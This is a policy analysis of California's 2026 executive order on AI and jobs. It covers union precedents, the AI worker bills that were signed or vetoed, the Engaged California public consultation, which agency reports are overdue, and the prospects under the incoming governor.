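The best-documented case dates from 1960, when West Coast shipping companies wanted to bring in machinery and end work rules that required extra handling of cargo. The longshore union agreed, and the companies paid about $29 million over five and a half years for early retirement and a wage guarantee. They also promised not to lay off fully registered longshoremen because of the machines.

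Productivity rose sharply, and cargo traffic grew so much that nobody needed the wage guarantee during the first agreement. Later, shipping containers eliminated far more of the work, and the union struck in 1971, partly over who would load them. Dock employment eventually fell a great deal, but much of the decline came through retirement.

That was a good result for the men it covered. Casual dockworkers had no such guarantee, and neither did the young people the ports would otherwise have hired. A similar AI contract would protect today's claims processors but not graduates looking for a first job. The longshoremen also had unusual power because they could close every port on the coast. California can't give insurance office workers that leverage by copying the terms of the longshoremen's contract into law.

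### Few exposed workers have a contract

Unions covered just under 7% of private-sector employees nationwide in 2024, compared with more than a third of government employees. California's private-sector rate is somewhat higher, but probably no more than about 10%.

Only 1% to 2% of employees in finance, insurance, and professional and technical services belong to a union, and these industries employ many of the people with high AI exposure scores. The customer service center in the earlier layoff example would very likely have no union, so its workers would have nobody to negotiate over the chatbot for them.

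Non-union workers would therefore benefit from the Labor Agency's review mainly if it led to legislation. Reed Smith's *What's new in California's response to AI workforce disruption* suggests this could happen, with lessons from union contracts "possibly extended by law into non-union workplaces".

### What state law can copy

Federal law limits how California could do that. The National Labor Relations Act governs most private-sector bargaining, and Littler points out that states can't add to the subjects it requires employers to bargain over. Those subjects already include the effects of automation, such as job losses, retraining and pay.

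An employer with a duty to bargain must negotiate in good faith, but it doesn't have to agree, and after a genuine deadlock it can usually put its last offer into effect. Whether it must bargain over the decision to automate as well as its effects depends on the facts and the contract. Many contracts contain a management-rights clause that leaves such decisions to the company.

California has more freedom to set minimum standards for everyone. In *Fort Halifax*, the 1987 case on Maine's severance law, the US Supreme Court also rejected the argument that federal bargaining law overrode the state's rule. A general requirement to give workers three months' notice before AI eliminates their jobs could be defended on similar grounds. A law requiring non-union companies to bargain with employee committees would be much easier to challenge.

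Consultation is the hardest part to copy because non-union employees have no representative to consult. The state's Fast Food Council is one partial model. Its members include employers and workers, and it can raise the industry's minimum wage and recommend other standards to state agencies. A similar council for call centers could propose rules on notice and retraining without negotiating a contract for any one company.

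The Legislature can go further for government employees. State laws govern their bargaining, so legislators could require public agencies to negotiate over AI before buying it.

### The worker laws of September 30

Unions were meanwhile pursuing their own legislation. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that labor leaders pressed for nine AI bills and won seven. An earlier version of his story, published by Lost Coast Outpost as *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), has a less favorable headline because it was written before Newsom had finished acting on the bills.

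SB 951, on layoff notices, was one of the seven. The table shows the other six, of which three concern how employers manage people, one concerns patient care, and two failed.

| Bill | What it does or would have done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Bars employers from relying only on AI to discipline or fire someone | Signed |
| AB 1331 | Bans workplace surveillance tools in bathrooms | Signed |
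| AB 1883 | Bans predicting workers' emotional states and collecting brain data | Signed |
| AB 1979 | Gives health care professionals, rather than AI, the final say on patient care | Signed |
| SB 903 | Would have barred replacing mental health workers with AI | Almost certainly vetoed |
| AB 2575 | Would have protected health care workers who refuse to follow an AI recommendation | Almost certainly vetoed |

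In his report of the result, Johnson describes the two vetoed bills as protections for health care workers but does not name them. SB 903 and AB 2575 fit that description, and Lost Coast Outpost listed both as undecided shortly before the deadline.

SB 947 deals with a different problem from most of the order. It would help workers whom scheduling or productivity software marks for dismissal, but it would not have helped the 40 representatives whom the chatbot replaced, because their managers decided to eliminate the positions. How much it would help depends largely on how closely a person has to review the software's output. If software flags 60 warehouse workers and a manager approves all 60 dismissals in an hour, the company will say that a human made the decision.

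During the legislative process, the unions lost several provisions of SB 947 that would have made such a case easier to contest: an appeals procedure, workers' right to sue to make an employer comply, and coverage of contractors. As a result, the law does not protect a driver who works through an app as a contractor. Lorena Gonzalez, the state labor federation's president, said SB 947 "should be a stronger bill".

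AB 1331 looks especially narrow. The California Labor Code already bars employers from making audio or video recordings of employees in restrooms, locker rooms and changing rooms without a court order, so the new law should matter mainly for devices that don't record, such as sensors or badges that time how long someone is away. When Assemblymember Sade Elhawary introduced the bill in 2025, it also covered break rooms and employee cafeterias.

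AB 1883 could have more effect in call centers, although its reach is uncertain. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health care company Kaiser Permanente, told CalMatters that because of her hoarse voice, she had struggled with software that scores her empathy. Kaiser could argue that the score measures how she treats callers, while AB 1883 bans predictions about how she feels. A regulator would have to decide whether software can score her empathy without predicting her feelings.

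### Employers' objections

Business groups opposed the 2025 version of SB 947, which Newsom vetoed, arguing that it would burden companies of every size for using ordinary software, including scheduling tools. That was a fair complaint about a bill that required notices for many kinds of automated decision. It is much weaker against a law about discipline and firing, where a mistake can cost someone their income and reviewing the decision takes a manager perhaps an hour.

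They also objected that California already had rules on automated decisions. Newsom lists two sets in the order's preamble, one from the Civil Rights Department on discrimination and one from the state privacy agency. But the discrimination rules don't help a worker fired because of faulty software if the reason is unrelated to race, sex, age or another protected trait. The privacy rules mostly apply to larger companies and those that handle a lot of personal data. Gonzalez replied that no one should suffer "the indignity of being fired or disciplined by a robot" without human oversight.

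Employers have a better argument against long notice periods for technology. A casino can reasonably wait six months to install check-in kiosks, but the AI model a software company tests in March may be out of date by September. Unions could answer this objection by asking for notice of the effect on jobs rather than notice of a specific product. A company that will need fewer workers usually knows this before it chooses a supplier.

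Liz Shuler, president of the national AFL-CIO, called the nine bills "a floor to protect workers from the worst abuse of AI". The final texts broadly support that description. They limit some ways employers can use AI to watch and dismiss people, but apart from SB 951's disclosures, the signed laws in the table don't require notice, retraining or pay for anyone whose work AI takes over. Unions that want those things for non-members will have to seek them from the next governor.

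### Asking everyone else

Most Californians don't have a union to speak for them, but the order provides one other channel, Engaged California. This is the state's online program for *deliberative democracy*, in which people discuss a policy question with one another before officials decide it. The Office of Data and Innovation, a state office for improving public services, runs the program. Officials had used it twice before, with survivors of the 2025 Los Angeles fires and with state employees.

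The round on AI and work was the first open to every resident. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026), it had two phases:

1. **A questionnaire.** Anyone could sign up, describe how AI was affecting their work and suggest what the government should do. Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026) gives the dates as May 7 to July 2.
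2. **Small-group discussions.** A smaller number of participants discussed the ideas in live online sessions with a facilitator.

The Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you* explains that the office planned to choose the second group by lottery from people who had asked to take part. Staff used a large language model to help find themes in the comments and sort them for the final report, according to Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*. The model could have missed or merged some ideas, but the program makes its raw data available, so outside researchers can check the sorting.

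Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that more than 2,700 people took part, or about one in every 11,000 adults in the state. The problem is that participants volunteered, so people with strong feelings about AI and the time to write about them were more likely to sign up than a warehouse worker with two jobs. The small share would not be a problem in a random sample, because 2,700 people chosen at random would give results accurate to within about two percentage points.

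The governor's office said the discussion groups would be "reflective of the California workforce". A lottery can't achieve that by itself, because it reproduces any imbalance among the volunteers. Organizers can correct for age, region and industry with quotas, but not for interest in the subject. Staff had a dashboard that showed gaps in who had responded. AB 2103, a 2026 bill, proposed that the office report participants' demographics and what happened to their recommendations, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

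### What participants asked for

Newsom released the results on October 13. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), three themes had the strongest support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. Individual participants suggested testing models for bias before release and being open about data centers.

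None of the three themes is specifically about jobs, which is odd for an exercise that asked people about their work. A statewide survey by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Californians were anxious about AI's effects on job opportunities and inequality, though most thought it was important to economic growth. A national Pew Research Center poll cited in the CalMatters story found that job loss was the leading reason people gave for concern about AI.

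The program looks for common ground, which is a more likely explanation than the volunteers having different priorities. Almost anyone can agree that a company should answer for the harm it causes, but people who are equally worried about layoffs may disagree about whether the state should tax AI companies, pay for retraining or leave employers alone. The strongest consensus is therefore a poor guide to what worries people most, and the Labor Agency would learn more from the individual comments about work than from the three headline themes.

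### Too late for most of the order

Paragraph 14 tells agencies to use Engaged California's findings in all the work the order assigns, "to the extent practicable". The schedule made that difficult. The office had planned to publish its report in September but released it almost eight weeks after the August 19 deadline for the research review. EDD launched the tracker a week before the questionnaire closed.

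The agencies with October 15 deadlines had two days to use the published report, though staff could have shared drafts with them earlier. Agencies had a realistic amount of time, five weeks, only for the products due on November 17, which included the recommendations on layoff notices, severance and training. The findings also came 13 days after Newsom signed or vetoed the last of the year's bills.

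No agency appears to have published an account of how it used the findings. An agency that ignored them could plausibly say they arrived too late, and the three main themes include little about how to design severance or a training program. The next administration and the 2027 Legislature have more time to use what participants wrote, but legislators have no duty to read it because paragraph 14 applies only to state departments and agencies.

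## Checking what the agencies delivered

The order set deadlines for ten tasks, or eleven if the October 15 deadline also covers the AI playbook. By December 6, 2026, only the tracker was clearly public.

| Due in 2026 | Task (paragraph of the order) | Public status on December 6 |
|---|---|---|
| August 19 | Research review (1) | No public version found |
| August 19 | Dashboard (7) | Public since June 25 on EDD's *AI and the Labor Market* page, with monthly updates |
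| October 15 | Review of collective bargaining (4) | No public version found |
| October 15 | Review of training programs (5) | No public version found |
| October 15, on one reading | AI playbook (5) | No public version found; a related strategy is in progress |
| October 15 | Options on AI for the public good (9) | No public version found |
| November 17 | Cal-WARN recommendations (2) | No public version found |
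| November 17 | Safety-net review (3a) | No public version found |
| November 17 | Work Sharing workplan (3b) | No public version found |
| November 17 | Service opportunities (3c) | No public version found; the order requires no document |
| November 17 | Recommendations on links to training (3d) | No public version found |

EDD's summaries of business feedback are not in the table because the order gives no date for the first one.

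A report labeled "No public version found" may still have been delivered. The order allows agencies not to post their reports, so an agency could have sent its report to the governor on time without publishing it. A report could also be online but missing from search results, because search engines can take months to index agency pages. The label is least certain for the training review and the paragraph 3 items, which were checked only with general searches.

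The Office of the Governor of California announced the tracker on June 25, but the California Employment Development Department (EDD) later said it launched in July. EDD published its own introduction to the tool on July 24, which may explain the difference. Both dates are before the deadline.

In the same statement, EDD listed the tracker, the grant for a local workforce strategy and the AI-Ready California pilot, but no research review. This is only slight evidence that the review was late, because three other agencies were responsible for it. When Newsom signed the order, he promised "a new report" on warning signals but did not say who would be able to read it (Governor of California, 2026).

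The administration can publish quickly when it wants to. Newsom ordered recommendations on AI safety in September and released them in an 85-page report on November 18. The release came one day after the deadline for the Labor Agency's proposals on layoff notices, severance, Work Sharing and training.

### How a records request could settle it

The California Public Records Act lets anyone ask a state agency for a document without giving a reason. The agency has 10 days to say whether it has records it will release, and can take another 14 in unusual circumstances. A request that reached the Labor Agency on December 7 should get an answer by December 17, or by December 31 with the extension. The documents could take longer.

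A public records request should name the paragraph of the order and ask for the final document and the message the agency used to send it to the governor. The message would show the delivery date. If the agency refuses and cites an exemption, the document almost certainly exists.

If the agency replies that it has no records of the Cal-WARN recommendations, that would strongly suggest it missed the deadline, because the order required it to provide them to the governor. The same reply about the bargaining review would prove much less, since the order doesn't require a report on it.

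Agencies have some grounds for refusing to release these records. In *Times Mirror Co. v. Superior Court* (1991), the California Supreme Court let Governor George Deukmejian withhold his appointment calendars, partly to protect his decision-making. The Labor Agency could make a similar argument about severance proposals that Newsom is still considering. It would be a poor argument for withholding the research review, which is supposed to summarize academic work. The Public Records Act also exempts correspondence with the governor's office, but a long report would be hard to classify as correspondence.

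The agencies are a better place to request these records than the governor's office. A departing governor's records go to the State Archives, and he can restrict access to nonpublic ones for up to 50 years or until his death, whichever is later. The agencies should still have their own copies.

Reports that agencies owe the Legislature are easier to track because the State of California keeps a register of their due dates and filing dates, which includes the CalCompute plan. The order's products go to the governor, so they may never appear in the register. A legislator could still ask the Labor Agency for them at a budget hearing.

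### Five questions to ask of a recommendation

If the reports do appear, readers will need a way to tell a proposal from a statement of good intentions. Five questions do most of the work:

- What law or rule would have to change?
- Which agency would carry it out?
- What would it cost?
- Where would the money come from?
- How would anyone know whether it had worked?

"California should modernize Cal-WARN for the age of AI" answers none of them. A more specific recommendation, invented here for comparison, would be for the Legislature to amend Cal-WARN so that an employer cutting ten or more jobs because of automation must file a short online report. EDD would collect the reports for $300,000 a year from the General Fund. The change would count as a success if, by 2029, employers had reported at least half of the AI-related cuts they describe to investors. This version is specific enough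 for a reader to dispute.

"None" can be a good answer to the first or third question. For example, EDD could reword its Work Sharing page right away at almost no cost. The fourth question will be hard to answer for most of the ambitious proposals, because the unemployment fund is in debt and the state expects deficits.

The Cal-WARN recommendations also have to reflect current law. A recommendation to add an AI disclosure would be redundant now that SB 951 is law. Useful recommendations would address what SB 951 did not change, such as the coverage thresholds, notice period and penalties.

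### The test applied to the AI Workforce Blueprint

None of the order's recommendations is available to test. The closest published document is the charter for the AI Workforce Blueprint, the strategy that the California Workforce Association is writing for the 45 local workforce boards. Because the charter is a plan for producing that strategy, it is easier to test than a proposal on severance would be.

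The charter clearly identifies the association as the leader and gives the size and federal source of its grant. But the grant covers only the cost of writing the Blueprint. A board that adopts it will need staff time to carry it out, and perhaps software and training, and the charter has no estimate of those costs and identifies no funding for them.

The charter lists no legal changes. Probably none are needed, because boards can adopt the Blueprint voluntarily and may already spend federal training money on AI literacy. The charter would be clearer if it addressed whether legal changes are needed, especially if the boards' consultations identify a federal rule that hinders them.

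The lack of a measure of success is a more serious problem. The association wants a framework that any board "can adopt", a goal it could meet even if no board adopted the framework. A reasonable target would be for 30 of the 45 boards to use it by the end of 2028. A better target would be for people laid off from exposed occupations to find jobs sooner in the areas that adopt the Blueprint first than in similar areas that haven't yet adopted it.

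The California Workforce Association has some ways to catch problems early. Its invitation to boards, *California Workforce AI Strategy*, asks the three chosen boards to hold two meetings with local workers and employers, one for early ideas and one to vet a late draft. The boards also have quarterly check-ins with EDD and the Labor Agency. These meetings could improve the document, but they can't show whether it helps anyone find work.

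### From a proposal to a rule

What happens after a recommendation depends on what kind of change it asks for.

| Kind of change | Example | What has to happen | Earliest realistic start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency action | EDD clarifies that AI-related cuts can qualify for Work Sharing | The agency's director decides | Early 2027 |
| Regulation | A definition of "substantial part" for layoff notices | An agency with legal authority proposes a rule and takes public comment; the Office of Administrative Law approves it | Around October 2027 |
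| Budget | Money for the Employee Ownership Hub | The Legislature passes the money and the governor signs | July 2027 |
| Statute | Mandatory severance in large layoffs | Both houses pass a bill and the governor signs it | January 2028 |
| Federal approval | Letting boards spend more than a fifth of certain WIOA funds on training people who still have jobs | The state requests a waiver from the US Department of Labor | Mid-2027 |

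An agency can adopt a regulation only if a statute gives it the power. SB 951 doesn't expressly authorize regulations, so an agency that wanted to define "substantial part" would have to find its authority elsewhere. It would also have to allow at least 45 days for public comment. The Office of Administrative Law, which checks that state rules are lawful and clear, would have 30 working days to review the regulation.

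California cannot make some changes on its own. Federal law defines work-sharing programs as covering cuts in hours of at least 10%. Congress would have to change that definition before the state could extend Work Sharing benefits to smaller cuts, like the 6% one in the earlier insurance office example.

Proposals that are ready early will fit the 2027 legislative calendar better. The new Legislature meets on December 7, 2026. The governor must propose a budget by January 10 and revise it by mid-May, and the Legislature must pass it by June 15. Legislators will probably have until about the third week of February to introduce bills and until about September 10 to pass them. The governor then has roughly a month to sign or veto the last bills passed, and most new laws take effect on January 1, 2028.

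If the safety-net review recommends the wage insurance trial described earlier and the governor includes it in the May revision, legislators could approve the money in June, along with a companion budget bill that sets the rules. EDD could start enrolling people later that summer. If nobody takes up the trial until after the budget passes, an ordinary bill could authorize it from January 2028 at the earliest. Meeting that date would require a legislator to add the trial to a bill already moving through the session.

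Even an agency that met the November 17 deadline had only a few weeks to get a proposal into the January budget, which the Department of Finance prepares during the fall.

### The change of governor

Newsom leaves office on January 4, 2027, so he has 48 days to act on any recommendations that arrived on November 17. His successor is Xavier Becerra, a fellow Democrat and former US health secretary.

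The order doesn't end with Newsom's term. A California governor's orders normally remain in force until a successor rescinds or replaces them. Schwarzenegger's 2005 order on greenhouse gas targets outlasted his term, and Governor Jerry Brown built on it in his own order ten years later. N-6-26 has no expiry date, except that EDD's summaries of business feedback end after 2027. Its reports are addressed to "the Governor", so any delivered after Newsom leaves office would go to Becerra.

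But an order like this depends on a governor who asks for results. Becerra will appoint his own agency secretaries, and he could let the work lapse without rescinding anything. The open-ended tasks are the most likely to lapse, particularly GO-Biz's evaluation of worker ownership, which has no deadline, budget or required report. The tracker is safer because it already exists and EDD updates it every month. SB 951 is safer still, since only the Legislature can repeal it.

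Becerra's position on AI and jobs is unclear. His recent public commitments on AI concern safety. After Newsom released the November safety report, Becerra called it "a starting point that I will build on" (Governor of California, *What they are saying*, 2026) and promised to work with legislators on independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. He didn't mention layoffs, retraining or unemployment benefits in that statement.

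This may not predict what Becerra will do, because his position on AI safety has already changed. In September, neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to the safety guidelines Newsom had just set out, according to LAist's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). Two months later, Becerra was promising to go further than those guidelines. He could make a similar change on jobs, and the January budget will be the first real indication of whether he will.

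On December 1, Newsom said he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare for AI laws he expects to pass in the next few months. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that the planned order concerns bills based on the safety report. It mentions one senator's proposal to pace AI development and another's to set safety standards and require evaluations. The planned order doesn't appear to cover employment.

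Newsom told the same audience that a special session would let the new laws take effect immediately, but that is true only of urgency bills, which need a two-thirds vote. Other laws from a special session take effect on the 91st day after it ends. With a new Legislature about to take office, Wolffe thinks Becerra is more likely than Newsom to call a session. Becerra could include AI and jobs in it, though he has given no sign that he plans to.

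Ordering agencies to prepare early would make more sense for SB 951 than for bills that may never pass. Newsom could still tell EDD to publish guidance for employers before the law's disclosures become mandatory on January 1.

### Four verdicts on the order

Union leaders wanted action sooner, and their complaint looks justified in hindsight. All the binding rules workers got in 2026 came from legislation. Newsom couldn't have imposed those rules alone, but he could have asked for the Cal-WARN recommendations before the Legislature finished its work for the year.

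Lawyers who advise employers mostly saw the order as the first step toward new mandates. The firm Barnes & Thornburg warned that employers who dismissed it as a distant policy debate would "likely be caught flat-footed". K&L Gates made the same prediction of new mandates in the title of *California Lays the Groundwork for More Sweeping AI Workforce Regulation* (2026).

The law firms were right that a mandate was coming, but it came from SB 951 rather than the order. That bill was already before the Legislature when Newsom signed N-6-26. Law firms also have a commercial reason to tell clients to prepare.

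Reed Smith overstates the order by listing "biannual employer reporting" among its directives. The order requires EDD to report twice a year, but it doesn't require employers to give EDD any information. The firm cites SB 1162 as a precedent for reporting that grows into something stricter. That 2022 law did expand the state's pay-data reports, and it required many employers to put pay ranges in job advertisements. But the pay-data law had required companies to report from the beginning, so it is a closer parallel to SB 951 than to the order.

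The order can also be read as a way to gain time. Fisher Phillips noted that the 180-day review ran until after Election Day and "could actually work in employers' favor" while SB 951 was pending. Employer groups did use the review as a reason to wait. Local governments also had an interest in delay. The California State Association of Counties' *Governor Issues Executive Order on AI and the Workforce* pointed out that the bill would impose "a more burdensome version" of Cal-WARN on counties.

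The tactic failed on layoff notices, although counties did avoid the new duty. The charge is more persuasive on severance and income support, where the order let the governor announce an interest in May and leave any decision to his successor. It's hard to say how much delay this caused, because a bill might well have failed in 2026 even without the order, given the long deadlock between employers and unions over unemployment benefits.

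The best defense of the order is that California knows too little about AI and jobs to write good rules. Michael Bernick, a former EDD director who now practices employment law, told Axios (2026) that "we just don't know" what AI is doing to jobs. Ben Hyman, who helped build the tracker, told Route Fifty that its findings were "an early signal, not a call for any particular policy response".

That is a good reason to test wage insurance before paying for it statewide, or to study severance before requiring it, but not to put off disclosure rules, because employers hold much of the missing evidence and New York's experience suggests they won't volunteer it. The defense also assumes that people outside the governor's office can see what the agencies learned. If the research review stays unpublished, legislators writing bills in February will have learned little from it.
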